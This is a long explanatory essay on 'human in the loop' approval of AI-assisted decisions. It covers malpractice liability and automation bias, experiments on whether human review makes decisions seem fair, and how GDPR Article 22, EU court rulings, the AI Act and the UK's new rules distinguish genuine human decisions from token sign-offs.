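Researchers have not shown how much fear of liability adds to deference. People defer to AI even without that fear. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing torn knee ligaments, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* compared AI results that stayed in the patient's file with results deleted from it, a difference that should matter to a radiologist worried about evidence in a lawsuit. But the radiologists knew they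 were in a study and that no lawsuit could follow.

### Whether deference will become the standard of care

The incentive would be much stronger if the law required deference. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, predict that once machine-learning systems are demonstrably better at diagnosis than physicians, existing malpractice law will make machine diagnosis the standard of care. A physician who did not use the better system would be negligent. The law could then easily come to treat a physician who used the system but overruled it as negligent too, unless she could give a convincing reason. Hospitals might then question whether to keep paying physicians to confirm diagnoses they are afraid to change.

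Froomkin and colleagues regard diagnosis by machines alone as an unintended and undesirable consequence of malpractice law. They would revise the standard of care to require physicians to participate meaningfully in diagnosis. This would change the incentive, because a physician who signed whatever the machine proposed would breach her duty. Mock jurors may already have some sympathy for such a rule, since they were more lenient toward the radiologist who formed her own opinion first.

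The experimental evidence for the forecast is mixed. Tobia and colleagues found that the same factors influenced whether participants thought a decision was reasonable and whether they thought most physicians would make it. They inferred that the pressure to accept AI advice would grow as its use became common. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice was smaller in the American replication three years later. The forecast also depends on courts treating statistical superiority as decisive. Berz argues that it is not, and so far the public does not seem to be moving in that direction.

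### A model of penalties that are too small

In Bauer's 2026 model, large penalties can help protect human oversight. The penalty is the sum a company promises to pay its client if its AI-assisted work fails, and oversight is at risk when courts refuse to enforce promises that are large enough.

The reasoning starts from the fact that a client cannot see whether a provider's human reviewers could really rescue a bad AI output. A provider with good reviewers can afford to promise a large payment for failure, because it will seldom have to pay, so the promise works as evidence. But the client cannot always prove that a failure occurred. If she can prove it with probability θ, a promise covers her expected loss only if it is at least the value of the work divided by θ. Bauer writes θ as

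θ = θ₀ × (1 − *s*),

where θ₀ is the probability of proof when the checker is independent, and *s* measures how far the checker and the producer make the same errors because they use the same AI model. With θ₀ at 85% and *s* at 40%, θ is 51%. A provider doing $100,000 of work would have to promise about $196,000. American courts generally tie agreed damages to the actual or expected loss, so they would not enforce the excess. English courts allow more if the clause protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it.

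Bauer then adds a feedback loop based on three assumptions:

1. Providers promise the largest sum the law could allow. Courts enforce all of it if they recognise the upkeep of human reviewing ability as a legitimate interest, and otherwise award only compensation.
2. Courts recognise that interest only where the promises that clients expect courts to enforce are large enough to distinguish good providers from bad ones.
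3. Cases differ in how easy failure is to prove and in how far the parties share a model, and proof is never certain.

Under these assumptions, English law could settle in either of two stable states. If clients expect courts to enforce payments of more than about 1.77 times the loss, their expectations rise towards four times the loss, and the promises are evidence that the human reviewers are competent. If clients expect less, their expectations fall to plain compensation, and no promise is evidence of the reviewers' competence.

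Bauer's result depends heavily on the first assumption. He acknowledges that if courts enforced promises only at the level the market expects, rather than at the legal maximum, the threshold would disappear and expectations would generally fall to compensation. He also knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question. His figure of four times the loss comes from English litigation over a default interest rate, and he calibrated the model to such figures rather than estimating it from data on oversight.

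The second assumption is doubtful for another reason. The EU's AI Act already requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and a court could find a legitimate interest in that requirement without first asking whether contracts in the market distinguish good providers from bad ones. If it did, the low state might not be a trap. Bauer also acknowledges that parties can redraft the promise as an ordinary payment term, to which the penalty rule does not apply, so the trap burdens them with no more than the redrafting.

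Bauer's model is still useful for separating two kinds of liability. A provider that has promised a large payment has a reason to keep capable reviewers, while a reviewer who faces a large personal liability has a reason to protect herself, possibly by deferring. Bauer models only the provider's liability, so his result does not support punishing approvers more severely.

### Evidence from real claims

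Mock-jury experiments can isolate one cause at a time, which real trials do not allow, but they leave out most of a trial. Xi and Shroff (2025) note in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that participants received far less detail than real jurors. Tobia and colleagues add that real jurors would hear experts for each side argue over whether the physician should have followed the AI. Participants also judged only cases in which an injury had already occurred, so their answers cannot show how often accepting or overruling AI leads to one. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers on both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

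Malpractice insurers could supply better evidence. For each claim, they would need to record what the AI reported, whether the clinician saw it before forming her own view, whether she followed it, and who paid. They would also need to know how often clinicians accepted or overruled the AI without anyone suing. Otherwise a rise in claims after overrides might mean only that overrides had become more common.

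Such data would accumulate slowly. Ben Strong, the chief medical officer of Virtual Radiologic, told Carey that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 studies, or about one every seven years. At that rate, a hospital group that reads a million scans a year would see about ten claims a year, and perhaps only one or two would involve a disputed AI warning. Insurers would have to pool their records to collect enough cases.

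They would also have to compare similar cases. *Teleradiology and malpractice* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2026) criticises an analysis of American claims from 2010 to 2022, which found that claims over scans read remotely more often involved deaths and larger payments. The analysis did not match remote cases with comparable ones read on site, so it could not separate the effect of remote reading from differences between the cases. The same problem would arise if hospitals used AI mainly for urgent scans.

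Lawsuits over AI-assisted decisions may arrive sooner than they did for older technologies. In Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, compared with eight years for CT scans and four for MRI. But a verdict against a radiologist would show only whom the patient managed to hold liable. To learn who ultimately paid, researchers would also need the confidential settlements and the contracts that divide liability between hospitals and developers.

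## Whether a human step makes people feel fairly treated

An agency can make a claimant feel respected without respecting her. If its letter says that a caseworker reviewed her file, she may be satisfied even though the caseworker approved stopping her payments without reading the file. Conversely, a caseworker may spend an hour on a file, and the claimant, who receives only a form letter, will never know. Experiments and surveys can measure how fair people think a procedure is, but they can't settle whether it respects the people it affects.

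Perceived fairness still matters to governments. Psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and that litigants are more likely to accept a court's decision if they think the procedure was fair. An agency that automates decisions therefore has a reason to make them feel fair, though it also has a reason to spend as little as possible on doing so.

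### Human judges and robot judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked American adults to judge how a fictional man lost his case. They recruited 1,710 people for the first experiment, in which he was denied a refund on a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They recruited 5,086 for the second, which used only the bail case.

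The researchers randomly varied three parts of the story. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly accurate. John either had a hearing or did not, and if the algorithm was deciding his case, he spoke at the hearing to a computer that transcribed his words. The reasoning was either clear enough for anyone to work out how much each factor had counted or too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

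The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human in the first experiment and 0.58 points lower in the second. The table gives the second experiment's average ratings, calculated from the published regression results.

| Procedure | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Decision hard to interpret | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Interpretable decision | 4.94 | 4.32 |

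Participants rated the AI judge 0.23 points higher when it offered a hearing. But a hearing raised the human judge's rating at least as much, as did an interpretable decision, so neither feature closed the gap between a human and an AI judge who followed the same procedure. An AI judge that offered both scored about as well as a human who offered neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". A court could use this to make automation about as acceptable as a human procedure that lacks both features, though a human procedure that has them would still score higher.

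Ratings depended more on the kind of case than on whether a human or an algorithm decided it. The algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence received an average rating of 4.42, while the human arbitrator who refused him a refund received 3.59. One possible reason is that people distrust private arbitration whoever conducts it.

The researchers also estimated why participants preferred the human judge in the bail case. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29.3% of the gap, and beliefs about whether the judge had considered all the relevant facts explained 27.3%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective explained 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a chance to make his case explained only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the experiment could not test. If they are roughly right, people prefer human judges mainly because they expect them to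 do the job better, even after reading that the machine is highly accurate. This reason is closer to the corrective role of human approval than to the dignitary one.

### A human judge who reviews the case briefly

The 2022 experiments compared a human judge with a machine acting alone, so they did not test an approval step. Three of the same researchers and two colleagues later tested one in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority.

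*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the University of Hong Kong's announcement of a talk on the research, describes a further variation in which human judges, working with or without an algorithm, conducted either a thorough or a brief review. Participants again rated the robot court as less fair than the human court. Adding a human judge to the robot court eliminated the difference, even when the judge's review was brief.

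If the gap was about as large as in 2022, a brief look by a judge improved the ratings about as much as a hearing and an interpretable decision combined. The brief look would normally take much less work than a hearing.

The human reviewer closed the whole gap among White participants and among conservatives, but only part of it among Black liberals. Black participants also rated the mixed procedure as less fair than White participants did. Adding a judge may reassure people only if they trust judges, though other explanations would also fit. If a court's defendants are more sceptical than the average participant, a human approver will reassure them less than the average result suggests.

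### What job applicants would give up for a human decision

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) studied how much of something else people would give up for human involvement, which a rating does not measure. They asked 1,919 people looking for work in the United States to choose which of two imaginary hiring systems they would rather have evaluate them. Each person made eight such choices. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which safeguards they offered.

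| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that applicants chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
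| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

On average, applicants valued human involvement about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. They didn't value it more when the system made more errors, which suggests they valued it for more than catching errors. A human added 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. The value of an appeal also barely changed, although the most obvious use of an appeal is to correct a wrongful rejection.

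Wang and colleagues think applicants may value these procedures partly for their own sake, as a sign of respect. Another explanation they mention is that applicants may doubt whether an appeal would work in a system that makes many mistakes. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Applicants may also have misunderstood the human's role when AI screens applications first. She sees only the applicants who pass, so she cannot help anyone the AI wrongly rejects. Yet applicants valued her only three points less than a human who decides every case, and the difference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. Some may have imagined that they would pass, or thought that a person should make the final choice even if she does not consider everyone. Others may have seen the word "human" and assumed that someone would read their application.

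Human supervision may have less effect. Wang and colleagues cite a lending experiment by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in which adding a human supervisor did not change how fair people thought the decision was. Wang and colleagues suggest that a person who decides may matter more to people than one who only supervises. If so, approval reassures people more than monitoring does, even though participants in the hospital triage experiment blamed a nurse about equally in either role. The difference could also arise because Yurrita and colleagues asked for ratings rather than choices between two systems.

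### Reasons written for the individual case

People can get some of the reassurance that an approver provides even when there isn't one. In Germany, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how 4,250 people reacted to different kinds of reasons for official decisions in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. Participants read about an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student who had applied for a master's programme. Some participants read that an official made the decisions, and others read that an automated system did.

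Each participant received one of five kinds of explanation:

- the outcome alone
- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, which explains nothing
- the general criteria for such decisions
- the criteria and how they led to the outcome in this case
- the criteria and what would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

The last two kinds, which concern the individual case, made decisions seem fairer than general reasons or no reasons did. They improved the perceived fairness of the automated system's decisions more than the official's, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between them. In the American bail experiment, by contrast, an interpretable decision helped human and AI judges about equally. But the two experiments tested different things. John could have worked out how the judge's reasoning applied to him, whereas the German participants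 read an explanation that already spelled this out.

Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves rather than taking them from a working AI system. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of a good explanation, but not whether an agency's software could produce a true one. An agency could get the same benefit from an explanation that sounds specific but has little to do with how the model reached its result.

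### When people prefer the algorithm

People do not always prefer a human decision. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes one on university admissions in which participants thought an algorithm was fairer than a human in both its results and its procedure. Other experiments found no significant difference. In one that covered the media, health and the courts, people saw no difference overall, but thought algorithms were fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice.

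Henning and Langenbach cite the same admissions experiment, but their own German participants rated automated decisions as less fair overall across three cases, one of which was a university admission. So the subject of a decision does not by itself predict whether people will prefer a human or an algorithm. The review suggests that people prefer humans when they think a decision needs intuition or subjective judgment. They may also compare the algorithm with the particular humans they would otherwise face. In research on policing, how fair people thought decisions were depended on how well different social groups were represented. Henning and Langenbach also list traffic control among the areas where people have sometimes preferred automation.

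In an earlier experiment covered by the review, human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but people still ranked them below purely human ones, which conflicts with the 2026 finding on judges. Chen and colleagues' experiments deserve more weight for courts because they tested judicial decisions directly and had thousands of participants. They don't show that a brief review would work equally well in a benefits office, where the reviewer is a caseworker who has a queue of files and lacks a judge's prestige.

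### Two readings of the brief review

A defender of approval can take the 2026 result as evidence that people care about who has the final word. A jury that deliberates for only twenty minutes has still decided the case, and few people would say a computer could just as well have decided it. On this reading, participants understood that the judge's review was brief but still thought it important that she, not the algorithm, was responsible for the result. The job applicants' choices offer some support, because they preferred a human decision even when the systems had the same error rate.

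Alternatively, participants may have drawn a false conclusion about the quality of the review, assuming that an experienced judge can spot a mistake quickly and that even a brief look is therefore a real check. The 2022 estimates make this plausible, because beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained much more of the preference for humans than beliefs about voice or understanding did. Chen and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that their result raises the risk of human-washing.

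Organisations face a strong temptation to cut back on human review. If claimants respond as most of the participants did, the invented benefits agency could halve the time its caseworkers spend on each file and lose little of claimants' trust, even if the caseworkers then caught none of the wrong decisions to stop benefits. Wang and colleagues cite Sele and Chugunova (2024), who found that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate.

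Researchers could test the two readings by telling only some participants how well the reviewer performs. Everyone would learn that a judge briefly reviewed the recommendation, but one group would also learn that judges in this court change one recommendation in a hundred and miss four errors out of five. If that group still rated the procedure as fair as a purely human one, they would value the judge's authority for itself. If their ratings fell to the level of the robot court, the other group would have trusted the procedure because they misunderstood what the judge was doing.

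Until someone runs that test, the result helps the critics more, because they need only show that people do not distinguish a brief review from a thorough one, and participants did not. Defenders need to show that people still approve once they know the facts about the reviewer, which the experiments did not tell participants. Both sides could still be right, because a token approver would be useless to an organisation if people did not care about human decisions.

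### What the experiments mean for the two dignity claims

The 2026 result comes closest of these findings to supporting the strong claim that a decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. Ratings improved when a human was present and did not depend on how hard she worked. But this is evidence of what people believe, and they could be wrong about what counts as respecting them. The belief may also change. Chen and colleagues expected in 2022 that the gap might shrink or even reverse where algorithms could be shown to be more accurate. That would weaken the defence of human approval as a convention.

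The weak claim is that the human is valuable for what she does, such as listening and giving reasons. The experiments support half of this claim, because people value a hearing and reasons about their own case. John's hearing improved the ratings even though he lost. But people also value a hearing and reasons from a machine, which strengthens Aziz Huq's objection that software could perform the same functions.

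In older research on hearings, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that people thought a procedure fairer when they could give their opinion, even if it was too late to change the decision. A defender of the weak claim can argue that being heard has value apart from the outcome, which is the kind of value the 380 correctly stopped claimants would need. An agency could also use the finding to justify a comment box that nobody reads, but it would risk making the procedure seem less fair. Avery and Quiñones (2002) found that speaking up had this effect when people had little influence over the result.

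The job applicants wanted to be able to appeal to a person or ask for one from the start. A nominal approver gives them neither option, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the study's results add to the case for giving human attention to the people who ask for it.

### What studies of real decisions would add

Nearly all of these participants judged what happened to someone else, and none of them stood to lose anything. The job applicants imagined themselves as the affected person, but their choices were hypothetical and the safeguards required no time or effort from them. This matters because earlier research has found that people react differently to decisions about themselves than about others. A person who has just lost her income may care much more than these participants did about how the agency decided, or only about getting the money back.

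Real claimants also know less than the participants did. Participants were told who had decided and how closely the judge had looked at the case, whereas a claimant usually has only a letter. She may not notice or believe a sentence in it about a caseworker. Researchers could interview claimants a few months later to find out whether they remembered that sentence, and whether learning that the review took 4.2 minutes changed their opinion.

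The job applicants rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24, so some people go along with procedures they distrust. A benefits claimant has even less choice, because she cannot take her claim to another agency. If she does not complain, she may have accepted the decision or given up.

The invented agency could run an experiment with its own letters, as long as every version was true. One version would give only the decision and the reasons. A second would add that a caseworker had approved the stop, and a third would also state how long caseworkers spend on a file and how often they miss an error. Each claimant would receive one version at random, and all claimants would have the same right to appeal. The agency would then record how fair they thought the decision was, how many appealed, and how many appeals succeeded.

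The effect on appeals would matter most. Suppose that a quarter of the 16 claimants whose payments are wrongly stopped each day normally appeal, and that everyone who appeals wins. If the mention of a caseworker reassured claimants enough that only an eighth appealed, two more people a day would lose money the agency owed them, and they might rate the procedure as fairer than before.

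## How European law tells a real human decision from a signature

In the experiments on judges, people judged a procedure with a brief human review to be as fair as one with a thorough review. European data protection law treats the two differently. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which can include a decision that a person signed.

### How Article 22 works

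Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Stopping a benefit, for example, has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble mentions other cases, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A film recommendation would normally fall outside the rule.

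The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use personal data, which here is usually the deployer. Under the exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, the person has the rights to human intervention, to give her view and to contest the decision. Under the third exception, for automated decisions authorised by law, that law must provide its own safeguards. The controller must tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Further limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

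The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle, whether or not the person invokes it. The court rejected another possible reading of the article's phrase "right not to be subject to", under which a decision could stand until someone objects.

The invented benefits agency would find it hard to use the exceptions for contract and consent, because it has no contract with its claimants and consent means little from someone who needs the money for rent. It could stop payments automatically only if a law authorised it to.

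### What a deployer gains by adding an approver

If a caseworker genuinely decides each case, Article 22 does not apply. The agency then needs no authorising law, and the claimant cannot use the article to demand that a person review the decision. She also loses the right to information about the logic of an automated decision. She can still ask for a copy of her data, and national law will usually let her appeal.

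A private company has a similar incentive. A lender that refuses loans automatically under the contract exception must have staff available for applicants who want a human to intervene, and must be able to explain its scoring. If an employee approves each refusal instead, the lender can argue that neither requirement applies.

The applicant may be worse off when an employee approves the refusal of her application than when the decision is fully automated. Under the contract exception for automated decisions, she can put her case to a person who must be able to reconsider the result. An employee who approves the refusal beforehand need not hear from her at all. Article 22 thus lets human involvement before the decision replace the right to be heard by a human after it. This is a poor exchange under the weak claim about dignity, which holds that human involvement matters because of what the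 human does for the affected person.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

The EU's data protection authorities addressed token human approval in guidelines last revised in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the main passage. A controller cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

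By contrast, a decision is not solely automated if someone reviews the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding.

"Actual influence" may require reviewers to change some results, or only that they would change a result if the facts called for it. The first reading would penalise accurate systems, because a careful reviewer of an excellent model has little to change. The invented caseworkers approve 396 of 400 proposals, and 380 of those approvals are correct, so their agreement rate is weak evidence of whether their review is merely token. Their failure to catch 16 of the 20 wrong proposals is stronger evidence that it is.

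The AEPD recommends examining the approver's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The table applies its explanation of these criteria to the invented caseworker.

| Criterion | What to check | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether her job allows her to alter the outcome | She can reject any proposed stop |
| Competence | Whether she understands the subject, the system and its limits | She knows the benefit rules, but may not know the model's error rate |
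| Capacity | Whether she has the information, tools and time to intervene before the decision takes effect | She acts before the payment stops, but has 4.2 minutes and lacks the claimant's latest letter |
| Diligence | Whether she really scrutinises cases, and whether anyone checks that she does | She catches four errors in twenty |
| Independence | Whether she can disagree without pressure or penalty | Doubtful, if her manager questions her whenever she rejects many proposals |

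The AEPD illustrates a lack of authority with a prison officer who handles an algorithm's prediction that an inmate will reoffend. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision on parole, so his involvement doesn't count. The AEPD also warns that an organisation that has paid for a system may undermine staff independence by discouraging them from questioning it or limiting how many decisions they may dispute.

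In its example about time, someone who must check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, would have to read 21 pages a minute, which is generally not feasible. The caseworker also has 100 files a day. If each file is ten pages long, she has about 25 seconds a page, so whether she can check them properly depends on how much of each file matters.

None of this guidance sets a minimum review time or number of errors caught, or explains how to weigh a strong result on one criterion against a weak one on another. But the agency would struggle to defend leaving out the letter, because a reviewer who should consider all the relevant data cannot do so when some of it is missing, even if she has an hour for each file.

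### When a score counts as the decision

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice considered a case in which one company calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the assessment. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said it only gave its clients information, and they made the decisions themselves.

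The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. Such a score significantly affects the applicant, even before anyone at the bank has acted.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain its score, and the bank would not normally have the information to explain it. The Court therefore treated the score itself as a decision, which placed the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which had the information. A bank employee's signature on the refusal does not remove that duty if the score has in practice determined the result.

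It is less clear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The benefits agency both runs the model and stops the payments, so a court could conclude that there is no such gap. A claimant could answer that the danger of evasion is the same, since caseworkers follow the model's proposal at least as closely as the banks followed SCHUFA's score. But the phrase "draws strongly" has the same weakness as an agreement rate, because a diligent reviewer may also draw strongly on a score that has proved reliable. To tell her from a token approver, a court would still need to know what else she considered and when she would depart from the score.

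### Uber's reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal scrutinized Uber's human reviewers in a case involving four drivers. The drivers had lost access to their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud, and they argued that the company had in effect dismissed them automatically. Uber replied that employees on a specialist risk team had investigated each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

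The appeal court sided with three of the four drivers. As the German news site Netzpolitik explains in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome. Nobody had heard the drivers' side either. The court considered the reviewers' part little more than a symbolic act.

Uber lost largely because it had to prove what its reviewers did. If the drivers had carried the burden of proof, almost any signature would have defeated them, because they could not have shown how much an employee they had never met knew about their cases. Under the same approach, the benefits agency would need records of what its caseworkers saw, how long they spent and when they disagreed with the model, since a log of 400 approvals a day would mostly help people challenging its decisions.

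The court also considered whether the drivers had been able to give their side. European guidance does not require a hearing for human involvement to be meaningful. Although records alone can sometimes establish fraud, an accusation of fraud often depends on intention, which records rarely settle, so an investigator who relies only on the system's output lacks relevant information. A hearing therefore helps correct mistakes as well as respecting the dignity of the accused. This would apply equally to a claimant whom an agency accuses of fraud.

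On the same day, the court decided related cases about access to information. Six Uber drivers and a group of drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, wanted to know how the companies' systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. The court ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

### What the affected person can learn

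*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified how much a controller must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer could not afford it. The customer asked how the agency had reached that conclusion, and the dispute over the answer went to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The agency might meet the requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Henning and Langenbach tested a similar explanation in their German experiment and found that reasons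 specific to the case made automated decisions seem fairer.

Trade secrets do not automatically defeat a request for an explanation. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. According to the Court, the explanation is meant to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision. For example, an applicant who learns that an old address lowered her score can correct it.

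This right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions. A benefits claimant could use it to learn that her payments would have continued if the model had counted two job applications it missed. But if the agency convinces a court that its caseworker made a genuine decision, the GDPR does not require it to give that explanation, and the caseworker may be unable to give one. A company that wants to keep its model secret therefore has another reason to employ a human approver.

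### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies its oversight rules to high-risk systems whether they make decisions or only help people make them, so adding a human approver does not remove the duties. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so the Act covers the benefits agency's model. A system that plays only a minor or preparatory part in a decision can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles individuals.

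Article 14 is addressed to the developer, which the Act calls the provider. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
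- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also generally keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

These articles mostly do not require a person to approve each decision. It may be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to stop it. One exception is systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. In general, nobody may act on such an identification until two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though lawmakers can waive this for some police, border and asylum uses. The second signature helps only if the second person examines the match instead of trusting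 the first person's judgment.

The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it mainly concerns the corrective role. Articles 14 and 26 also support the accountability role, because they divide the work of preparing the overseer between the developer and the deployer. If the agency gave its caseworkers no training on the model, it would have breached its own duty and could less easily blame a missed error on the caseworker personally. This partly answers the liability-sink objection. But neither article specifies a minimum review time, so a court would have to infer one from the words "effectively" and "support".

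The AI Act's oversight rules do much less to protect dignity. The overseer need not hear the affected person or reply to her. Article 86 comes closest. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of most listed high-risk systems, it gives the affected person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a human makes the final decision, so it may partly make up for the information people can lose when human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

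The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the AI part of the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage* reports that the amendments are in force. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the benefits model, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). Until the duties begin, Article 22 remains the main European rule against token approval in a benefits office.

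### The proposed change to Article 22

The rest of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR itself. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also make it easier to use the exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. At present, the fact that a human could make the decision equally well can be evidence that automation was not necessary. Under the proposal, that fact would no longer be enough to rule out the exception.

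In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to cases that workers or regulators had already won. According to Netzpolitik, they concluded that the rules would have strengthened Uber's position against the dismissed drivers. Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them, even though employees could have made the decisions. The drivers might also have found it harder to obtain their data, because the proposal would let companies resist access requests made for purposes such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute.

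The easier exception might also give companies less reason to use token approvers. If Uber could lawfully dismiss drivers automatically, it would have less need to claim that its reviewers made the decision. It would then owe the drivers human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, as long as those safeguards stayed in the law. Some drivers might do better if Uber admitted that the decision was automated than if it relied on a review that nobody can inspect. But they would have to ask for the intervention after losing their income, and Uber would no longer have to show that a person had considered their cases before the dismissal.

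The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. The preamble to the Council's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But it keeps the easier contract exception, and adds that a controller should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. This does not require the controller to prefer a human decision.

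The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's summary from late November. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged for now. The contract exception would make little difference to the benefits agency in any case, because the agency has no contract with the people it pays.

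### The United Kingdom's new rule

Britain has already made a larger change through its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the British GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in effect since 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in most cases, provided that they inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, which would include many decisions about disability benefits.

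The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A British benefits agency would have less reason to employ a token approver than an EU agency, because it could often automate decisions openly. It would still have some reason, because the four safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

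On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the person involved must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The caseworker formally meets both conditions. Her involvement must also be active and genuine, according to the same article, and her agency would have difficulty meeting that condition.

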